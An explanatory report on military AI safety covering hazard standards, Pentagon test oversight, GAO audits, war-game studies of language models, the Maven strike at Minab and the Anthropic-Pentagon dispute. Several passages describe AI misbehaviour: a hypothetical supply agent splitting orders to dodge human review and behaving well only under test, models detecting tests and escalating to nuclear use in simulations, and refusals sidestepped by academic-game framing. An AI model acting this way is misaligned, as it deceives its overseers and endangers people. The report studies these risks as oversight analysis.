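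In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported several American missiles. Under the rules, the officer Stanislav Petrov should have treated the warning as real, but he correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An armed force that automated his job to save time would remove the human judgement that served as the safeguard in this case.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, drew on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks in *Technology Roulette* (2018). He predicted that the American national security establishment would lose control of what it created "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways". He argued that superior weapons may deter attacks, but that this does not prevent accidents. New technology also spreads to countries that may spend less on safety. Danzig did not say how likely a catastrophe was, and thought nobody could estimate the risks reliably.

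He had little faith in keeping a human in the loop, and told Breaking Defense that designers "can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think". He wanted them to build in protections from the start, as they had with nuclear weapons. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, a Nautilus Institute essay, questioned whether the Pentagon would give up "sexy new but unassurable technology" even in its most important nuclear systems.

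### Failures that are harder to see

Commanders' dislike of faulty weapons helps safety most when the faults are visible. If a drone chases a friendly truck during training, soldiers will complain and the manufacturer may lose the contract. Even visible faults can take more than a decade to address, as the Patriot's history shows.

A military has less incentive to prevent escalation between opposing machines. If two countries use software that answers cyberattacks automatically, one system could mistake a fault for an attack and retaliate, and the other would respond. This could happen even if both systems had passed all their tests, because neither country can test its software against the other's secret system. Hendrycks and colleagues cite MonsterMind, which the US National Security Agency was developing to block cyberattacks automatically, according to a 2014 leak. The leak also suggested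 that MonsterMind might one day strike back without human involvement.

An officer who insists on a pause for human approval has to justify giving up speed, which visibly helps the unit every day, to prevent a runaway exchange that may never happen. Neither side can remove this danger alone, because each controls only its own weapons. Political leaders have more reason than unit commanders to worry about it, because they would have to deal with the resulting war.

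A military's incentive to invest in safety is weakest when a capable system has the wrong goals but behaves well during testing. The commander still wants obedience but sees no sign of disobedience. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong described how a system might seem benevolent while it was weak and cause great harm once it had more power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this a treacherous turn. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result, so the concern no longer rests on theory alone. A good test result could then make the situation worse by encouraging the military to give the system more authority.

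No developer, civilian or military, has a test that reliably reveals a model's goals. But outside researchers can examine a commercial model and publish what they find, and a company is less likely than a military to connect its model to weapons. A military that uses a company's model also inherits the company's alignment work, good or bad.

Armed forces have some experience with a related problem, the disloyal insider, which gives them an advantage over start-ups that have never had to guard against spies. They vet people who handle nuclear weapons, but they also require two people to be present for sensitive tasks, and many of the weapons have locks that need a code from a higher authority. A military could limit an AI agent in the same way, by requiring separate approval before it takes a serious step.

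These rules would be harder to apply to software that makes thousands of decisions an hour. Having a second AI approve the first one's decisions would be faster, but if both were copies of the same model, they might share the same wrong goal. The two checks would then look independent but could fail together, which is the hidden common failure Sagan described.

### Language models in simulated crises

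Researchers have begun to test language models for dangerous behaviour by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had frontier models play out nuclear crises by choosing moves on a numbered scale. Nuclear threats began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of a strategic strike at 850, with all-out nuclear war at 1000.

All the models made nuclear threats. They used tactical nuclear weapons less frequently, though they were often willing to, and all-out war was rare. In two cases OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose escalation levels of 950 and 725, and a random element in the simulation raised both to 1000, the level for all-out war. No model made even a symbolic concession when losing. Payne suggests that training may teach models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

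*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of a prompt changes how much pressure models choose to apply in a conflict. Two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium by choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Levels up to 5 are diplomatic and economic, level 9 publicly arms nuclear weapons, and level 10 launches them, which eliminates the opponent and ends the game. The researchers gave each of nine models the same nine-round history in different languages and compared the choices made in the tenth round. The rest of the title is "try asking it in Japanese", which implies that the language made a difference. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

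We can't tell from any of this how likely a real war is, or whether a government would follow a model's advice. A game's designers decide what counts as success. In the oranium game only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so Beta cannot retaliate, and a model that launches may just be playing to win. Results for one model may not hold for its successor, and GPT-5.2 is already out of date. A model that can tell a simulation from a real crisis may also choose differently in a real one.

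The studies are better evidence of weak safeguards. When asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, several models in the oranium game study refused to answer, particularly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. All nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Armed forces regularly run war games, so a military planner could get past such a refusal unintentionally by describing an exercise accurately.

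## What do military AI programmes do about safety in practice?

The Pentagon had safety procedures for dangerous equipment long before it bought language models, so it does not have to depend on a chatbot's refusals. Engineers list a new weapon's hazards, testers try to make it fail, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them. Since 2021 the department has also had six tenets for the responsible use of AI. These safeguards remain formally in place, but since 2025 the department's leaders have cut the staff behind one of them, left another short of people and told everyone to move faster.

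### From a list of hazards to a signature

Military engineers assess hazards under a standard called MIL-STD-882E, which dates from 2012. They write down the ways a system could kill or injure people or wreck equipment. They then grade each hazard by the worst accident it could credibly cause and by how likely that accident is over the system's life. A catastrophic accident, for example, kills someone or costs at least $10 million. The two grades together give a level of risk:

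| Worst credible accident | 1 in 100 or more | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Engineers must try to reduce the risk in a fixed order. They remove the hazard from the design if they can. If they can't, they add a physical safeguard such as an interlock or, failing that, a warning device. They rely on procedures and training only as a last resort. The Patriot crews who kept their launchers on standby in 2003 were following a procedure, the weakest kind of protection, and it failed within about a week. Someone must sign for any risk that remains. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only a service's top acquisition official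 can accept a high one.

The standard's drafters knew that software fits this scheme badly. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a metal part will fail, but they can't do this for new code. So they grade software by how severe an accident it could cause and how much control it has. If it runs something deadly and nobody could step in, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. Part of this process doesn't work for a neural network, because its code is short and much the same from one model to the next, while its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no reviewer can check line by line.

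*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes three kinds of test. In developmental tests, contractors and officials look for faults in the design. In operational tests, government testers find out whether the weapon works in realistic conditions, traditionally using the first small batch off the production line. Live-fire tests measure how well a weapon survives attack and how much damage it does. The armed services run most of these tests. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the operational and live-fire tests and must approve the operational test plans for major programmes.

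Ordinary testing cannot practically establish a very low accident rate because it would take too many trials. If a system gets through n independent trials without an accident, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. They would need about 3,000 accident-free trials to support a claim of less than 1 in 1,000, and about three million to support the 1 in a million in the last column of the table. Simulations can provide that many trials, but the results are reliable only if the simulated enemy behaves like the real one.

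Directive 3000.09 adds a review by senior officials for some autonomous weapons. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition must then approve it before fielding. The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders can exercise judgement over the use of force, that the weapon will stop or prompt for instructions if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If the weapon's software changes after testing, including through machine learning, testers must check again for changes in its behaviour.

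The review has large gaps. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend crewed ships and bases against attack. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. A waiver might be reasonable for one weapon in one emergency, but officials who believe they are in a permanent race could describe almost any need as urgent.

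The responsible-AI tenets cover far more systems than the Directive, but with less force. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, issued them in a memo in May 2021. They cover governance, users' trust in AI, safety throughout a product's life, how requirements are set, cooperation with allies and others, and staff training. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work. Unlike the Directive, they apply to software that only gives advice. But Alissa Czyz, who led GAO's recent audit of responsible AI, stressed that they came in a memo, "not a department instruction", according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story on KJZZ. The department must therefore review a strike drone, but is only strongly encouraged to apply the tenets to the software that tells an officer where to send it.

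### Could these checks catch a misaligned model?

The imaginary navy supply agent described earlier splits its orders into small batches to avoid human review. Engineers carrying out a hazard analysis would find this risk only if somebody thought of it, and they would then struggle to grade it. The columns of probabilities suit random failures, such as a valve that sticks. The agent avoids review whenever review gets in its way, so the chance is close to zero in some conditions and close to one in others.

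Hazard analysis would be more useful for limiting the damage. It ranks changes to the design above rules for users, so engineers might build a payment system that requires a human signature once a month's orders pass a certain total, however the agent divides them. This safeguard would work even if nobody ever learned what the agent was pursuing. It would be harder to build for an agent that writes software or works on many networks, because there would be no single point where all its actions could be checked.

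Operational testers would catch the agent only if their trial included the slow reviews that give it a reason to cheat, and if they checked how it had placed the orders as well as whether the parts arrived. Even then, a model that recognised the trial might follow the rules until the trial ended. Model updates add to the problem, because operational testing developed around products that stay much the same for years, while the Pentagon now wants new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

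The senior reviewers would never hear about the agent, because it is not a weapon. If the same model controlled an armed drone, they would have to ask about unexpected behaviour, but the answers they got would come from the same tests.

Monitoring after fielding has the best chance of catching cheating, because it covers what the agent does when the stakes are real. A clerk who read the order records might notice hundreds of purchases just under the limit. The tenets encourage this kind of monitoring, but it depends on good records, staff with time to read them and somebody who knows what cheating would look like. Buying a model from a company also limits what the military can inspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force respondent told GAO that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A Marine Corps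 respondent said that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems.

The four safeguards can make a badly behaved system less dangerous if someone has the time and authority to apply them, but none of them can reveal a model's goals.

### Orders to move faster

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the operational test office to drop every function that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. *MIT Technology Review* reported that the office would shrink from 94 people to about 45. The services still run their own tests, and the office must still approve test plans for major programmes, but the order left it with fewer people to check whether the tests were hard enough. Those checks matter because a service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to want it to pass. In November Hegseth directed the department to reduce test oversight further and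 simplify test requirements.

Hegseth had some grounds for impatience. GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, compared with 10 years for a similar group in 2019. The auditors mostly attribute delays to unrealistic initial plans that testing exposes, though programme managers often blame the problems that turn up in testing. The auditors recommended involving testers from the start, testing in repeated cycles and consulting users throughout. The policies for the programmes that take most of the weapons budget largely lacked these practices. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

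Earlier and more frequent testing would probably help both speed and safety, as it seems to have done for the Air Force's Kessel Run software, so the November order is not bad in itself. GAO sent the Pentagon its draft before the order and did not assess the order's effects. Those will depend a lot on whether the department adds testers at the beginning of programmes or only removes them at the end.

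Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI first" force on what GAO describes as a wartime footing. It also redefined responsible AI to include using models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. Hegseth's department and Anthropic later fell out over this demand.

The strategy memo is best known for its advice to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth made the same point that month in a speech at SpaceX. In the speech, he probably meant imperfect agreement between Pentagon offices, since he had just complained about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", as quoted by KJZZ. To an AI safety researcher, the phrase sounds like a willingness to field models with the wrong goals. The likelier reading is only a little more reassuring, because some of the offices that would no longer need to agree are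 the ones that check whether AI is safe.

In April the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on choosing what to attack. A new chapter describes AI that starts actions while people watch. It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The chapter warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision followed several years of work and gave more attention to reducing civilian harm.

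Doctrine does not override the Directive. If an AI system started an attack under human monitoring, the weapon would presumably count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and need senior approval, unless it fell under the exemptions for defending ships and bases. It would be harder to decide what counts as the weapon if one program picked the target, a second chose an aircraft and a third sent the order. Each program might look like decision support on its own, even though together they would select and engage a target.

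### NSPM-11 and the missing revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, the national security memorandum that ordered the Directive's update. The White House wants speed, but it also wants every AI system that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines each of these terms.

- Reliability is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
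- Robustness is keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones.
- Steerability is being able to shape how a system behaves internally so that it pursues chosen objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

Military testers have worked on the first two for decades. Steerability is close to what researchers call alignment, and controllability is close to keeping a system correctable. Their inclusion is striking in an order about moving faster. But neither definition covers whether a model has really learned its objective or would keep accepting correction.

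Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on all four qualities, to propose a test range for national security AI, and to produce standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October. The research and the test range depend on money from Congress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* praises the standard's precision but says its value depends on the means to verify it. Under President Biden, the government sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. Trump's approach moves testing into the national security agencies, which lets testers use secret data but makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. Small Wars Journal notes that the new memorandum also drops its predecessor's layers of review before deployment.

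One clause in the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is meant to prevent a supplier from switching off software that a commander is relying on in battle, but it could also make a misaligned model harder to fix. If a company discovered a dangerous fault in a model already running on classified networks, it could not turn the model off or repair it on its own authority. It would have to persuade officials who may be in the middle of an operation and cannot easily judge the fault for themselves. The clause would do less harm if agencies had to act on such warnings within a fixed time, but the memorandum does not spell out that duty.

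The update to Directive 3000.09 was due on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. The memorandum gave only general aims for the update, including respect for the chain of command and "deliberate" adoption, and required a fresh review every year. A revision could shorten the senior review, widen its exemptions or extend it to software that only recommends targets, and these changes would affect safety in very different ways. Some of the new policy may be secret, because Trump ordered a classified annex to the memorandum within the same 90 days.

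### Ten projects out of 378

GAO's latest audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), gives a rare view of how the tenets work in practice. It counts 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had reported by February, though officials thought the true number was probably higher. The auditors asked ten parts of the department, including all the main services, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command, about one AI use each. These included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

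Six of the ten officials said they had identified risks in operational use, and four had not. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after fielding, and three did not know whether there would be any, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). All ten had done something to apply the governance tenet, and nine had set up oversight bodies or started doing so.

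The purpose of a hazard analysis is to find risks, so the four projects that had found none may deserve more concern than the six identified risks, which news reports have tended to treat as bad news. Some of those four may have been at too early a stage, which Czyz said was true of several projects. The four projects with no matching requirements may be less worrying than they first seem, since a contract for a tank-recognition program can demand accuracy without using the vocabulary of the tenets. But a requirement obliges a contractor to do the work, and a contractor facing a tight deadline may drop safety work that the contract doesn't require.

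The three who did not know about monitoring are the most troubling, because their own organisations had asked them to answer for the project.

Ten cases can't show how common these problems are, and GAO does not claim that they can. The auditors did not choose the cases at random, and even in a random sample, finding a problem in four of ten cases would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent of the department's projects. The cases do show that the gaps exist in several organisations, in projects that officials were willing to discuss with an auditor. They can't show any effect of the January strategy, because the survey ran from June to August 2025, though GAO updated its case descriptions until March 2026.

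The audit's evidence on staffing is stronger because it covers the whole central office, not just a sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, including an ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The division belongs to the office of the chief digital and AI officer, which reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the head of research and engineering. By April, 29 of the 64 lines of work from the 2022 plan were still incomplete.

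A council that was supposed to help the military services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Staff in four organisations told GAO that cooperation would have helped solve problems they ran into during the gap. The council stopped meeting while Biden was still president and more than a year before Hegseth's strategy, so the race for AI cannot be the whole explanation. The lapse, like the Army's long neglect of Patriot training, seems partly due to ordinary bureaucratic drift.

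The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that three Democratic senators wrote in September that agencies were putting speed ahead of "effective governance". The AI office may be changing again. Soldier Systems Daily (2026) published an October announcement from a Pentagon "Super Intelligence Office", which supports the Maven targeting system and aims for an "SI-First" military. This appears to be the same office under a new name, and the name is not evidence that the Pentagon has superintelligent AI.

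### Maven and the school in Minab

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026 and was the largest known test of Maven, which started in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system, now built by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, so each target got more attention than this average suggests, but the pace left little time to reconsider a strike.

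One strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and killed an estimated 120 children. Press reports citing US officials have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon announced an investigation but had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

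The press explanations could all be true, but they point to different failures. If the records of the site were years out of date, human planners could have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after intelligence officers picked the wrong building, and databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. If Maven put the school on a list and an officer approved it without checking it properly, part of the failure was that the officer deferred to the software. If the software produced targets faster than anyone could check them, the system as a whole was unsafe even if each officer did a reasonable job in the time available.

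Investigators could distinguish between these possibilities using Maven's records, which should show who or what first proposed the target, how old the images were, how long reviewers spent on it and what happened to any warning. Until the Pentagon publishes such information, nobody outside can tell whether AI caused the deaths.

Minab bears on the risk that a person is formally in the loop but has little chance to exercise judgement. The safeguards were weakest against this risk. Maven does not need the senior review that an autonomous weapon would, because it advises and a person approves. The tenets do cover Maven, but only three staff work on them. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a model was pursuing goals of its own, which would be a less ordinary risk.

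### Britain and China

Britain has written more of its policy into rules for its own staff. The Ministry of Defence adopted ethical principles for AI in 2022 and, in 2024, issued JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that covers systems from planning to retirement. Named senior officers answer for responsible AI in their parts of the organisation. Their report, *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025), describes a panel drawn from defence, universities, industry and civil society that has met ten times.

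Giving one officer the responsibility makes it harder for an organisation to forget about it, as the Pentagon's council seems to have done. But the British report is the officers' account of their own work, and there is no public British equivalent of GAO's ten project-by-project answers. British promises on weapons are also hard to check. The government has said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but it declined a House of Lords committee's 2023 request to adopt a working definition of them.

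Much less is public about China. The White House memorandum accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but offers no evidence. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and war and found more caution. Defence experts worried about poor data, weak sensors and networks, and whether commanders could trust AI systems. Journal articles don't show what the army does in practice, and the experts may have little influence. Still, the articles suggest that some Chinese specialists see unreliable AI as a military weakness, which is also why American commanders care about reliability.

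### Has race talk displaced safety engineering?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, predicted much of this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They start from risk thresholds, the levels of danger a society decides to tolerate. Cold War engineers set such thresholds for nuclear systems, and later safety-critical and military equipment has had to meet similar standards. No public process has set thresholds for AI.

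Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations use a supposed arms race and speculative fears of human extinction to justify taking more risk now, and replace established safety methods with vaguer ones under the same names. They call this "safety revisionism". As a result, they argue, armed forces adopt models in the name of national security that would fail the older standards, and become less secure. They want general-purpose models to meet the same requirements as any other defence system.

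Events since then support part of this. Hegseth and the targeting doctrine both cited competition to justify faster adoption, and the Pentagon's definition of responsible AI now includes freedom from suppliers' restrictions. A chatbot's score on a company's safety benchmark is also of very little use to a military engineer, who has to estimate the chance of a fatal accident. An officer who hears that a model is "safe" could easily take a good benchmark score to mean a low risk of fatal accidents.

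The criticism of researchers who worry about extinction is weaker. Many of them have called for slower development, and Hegseth did not invoke extinction when he asked for speed. But some people have used the danger of powerful AI as a reason to race, as Aschenbrenner did when he argued that an American lead would leave time for alignment. The criticism fits them much better than it fits the rest of the AI safety world.

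It is also doubtful whether the older methods can do what Khlaaf and Myers West ask of them. Engineers who applied MIL-STD-882E strictly to a frontier model could not analyse its workings in the way the standard requires for software in full control of something deadly. They would have to keep the model out of that role, or put a person or a simpler device between it and the danger. An established safety engineer would probably recommend this, and it may be the right answer for weapons. It helps less with a planning or supply agent, which might cause harm through hundreds of individually harmless steps that no hazard list anticipated. Researchers studying misaligned models are asking questions about such cases that the old standard leaves out, even if they cannot yet answer them.

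## What happens when a company's safety limits conflict with military demands?

The old safety standards would keep a frontier model out of any role in which it alone controlled something deadly. In 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, insisted on a similar rule in its contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude, its general-purpose model, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by banning the company's products from its systems and from its contractors' defence work.

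### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 also Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the terms of use allowed some things that Anthropic forbids ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At the time, the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later one of its four AI contracts worth up to $200 million.

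In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, exchanged drafts for three months. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required the "any lawful use" clause in all of the department's contracts to buy AI.

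Relations got worse after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that month. An Anthropic executive had commented to one of the Pentagon's software vendors about the use of Claude in an operation, which press reports identified as the Maduro raid. Michael thought the executive was questioning whether that use was proper. It is unclear what the executive asked, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

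Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might force it to supply Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that the department can't do without it.

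Amodei refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk* mentions only one earlier public use of this power, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported ties to Russia.

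### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Congress passes the laws of war and surveillance, commanders act within them, and voters can remove the people at the top. Amodei is unelected, and although his limits may be sensible, his successors could change them. Another company might also have worse reasons for its limits. In 2023 Elon Musk said he had refused an emergency request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea, which Ukraine wanted for an attack on the Russian fleet. An army that depends on a company's product has good reason to worry about decisions like that.

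The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, backed the Pentagon in court. It argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything, according to its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Michael said the department wanted to use AI without having to call Amodei for permission to shoot down a swarm of enemy drones, as MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic's AI* reported. He later told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to phone in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a poor offer, because a crew facing incoming missiles has no time for a phone call.

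The example works less well as an objection to the limit itself. An interceptor that destroys uncrewed drones need not kill anyone, so a ban on *lethal* autonomous weapons might not cover it. The two sides could probably have written an exception for such defences into the contract in advance.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. But he argued that a developer knows how its own models behave and fail, and he did not think Claude could yet choose targets reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a promise to follow it would do little to protect Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

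The argument about reliability should no longer apply if models become reliable enough, while the argument about surveillance gets stronger as they improve. One objection to the reliability argument is that the Pentagon has its own testers and can judge for itself, but this is less convincing since Hegseth cut the office that checks their work by about half. A limit in a contract is a useful backstop when the buyer's own checks are weak, even if the supplier is not the ideal party to set it.

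Scripps News' *Trump directs all government agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI tools* reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, called the talk of surveillance and autonomous weapons "fake". He also noted that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. If the Pentagon wanted neither use, accepting the limits would have constrained it little at the time. But officials may reasonably not want to make permanent promises to a private company, and the revised targeting doctrine leaves room for completely autonomous systems.

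Both sides also made the limits sound stronger than they were. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The software scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. In practice the limits were a promise by the Pentagon, which Anthropic could enforce only if it found out about a breach. They therefore posed less danger to troops than Michael suggested, and also gave everyone else less protection than it seemed.

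### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law sends challenges to a different one.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
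| Ruling | for Anthropic, 27 August | for the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | to punish criticism | because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Michael warned in it that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin wrote that the only remaining justification was that officials did not trust a company that had criticised them in the press. She doubted even that, because Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say "we are very close here" about a new contract. Officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's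 Mythos model.

Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She blocked the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She objected to these measures as punishment, but did not question the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, which nobody in the case disputes.

The appeals judges in Washington had shown sympathy for the Pentagon in April, when they refused to suspend the designation while the case went ahead. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military purchasing during the war with Iran. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's final opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined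 it.

Katsas relied mainly on a broad reading of "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and because training changes what the product does, he considered this manipulation. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but thought the 2018 law concerned what a supplier does, not why. He could therefore disagree with Lin's result without rejecting her reading of the other law, which requires an adversary.

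He then asked whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, given the argument over the overseas operation and Claude's refusal of some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that a company "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" might leave the Pentagon with a critical defence system that failed to engage.

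The worry that Claude might refuse lawful requests is reasonable, but the CDC example is weak evidence for it. The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the refusals. Still, a model that has learned to refuse one kind of request may also refuse similar lawful ones, and testers cannot try every request in advance. If Claude is too unreliable to pick targets, its refusals may be unreliable too. However, Claude Gov does not change after installation, and the Pentagon tests every new version before approving it. Lin noted that the government had not explained in the record why this testing would miss the problem.

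Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that was open about its restrictions. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether that reading would also make a supply-chain risk of a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

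The reading affects AI developers most directly. Every company trains its models to refuse some requests, and much alignment work consists of changing what a model will and won't do. If all such training is manipulation, almost any commercial model qualifies, and the Pentagon needs only a reasonable fear that the training will get in its way. The ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to object, and a different defence secretary might welcome the refusals. But if the secretary does object, a company can no longer count on the law to protect it.

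On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, among them Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser. They objected that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before making the formal determination, "conclusion first and justification later", according to MeriTalk. They warned that the ruling would discourage companies from adopting safeguards and could leave the government without access to the best models while it competes with China.

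The objection about timing seems stronger than the majority allowed. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the majority treated the procedural failings as harmless because a proper process would not have changed Hegseth's mind. But that is very close to what the former officials complained about.

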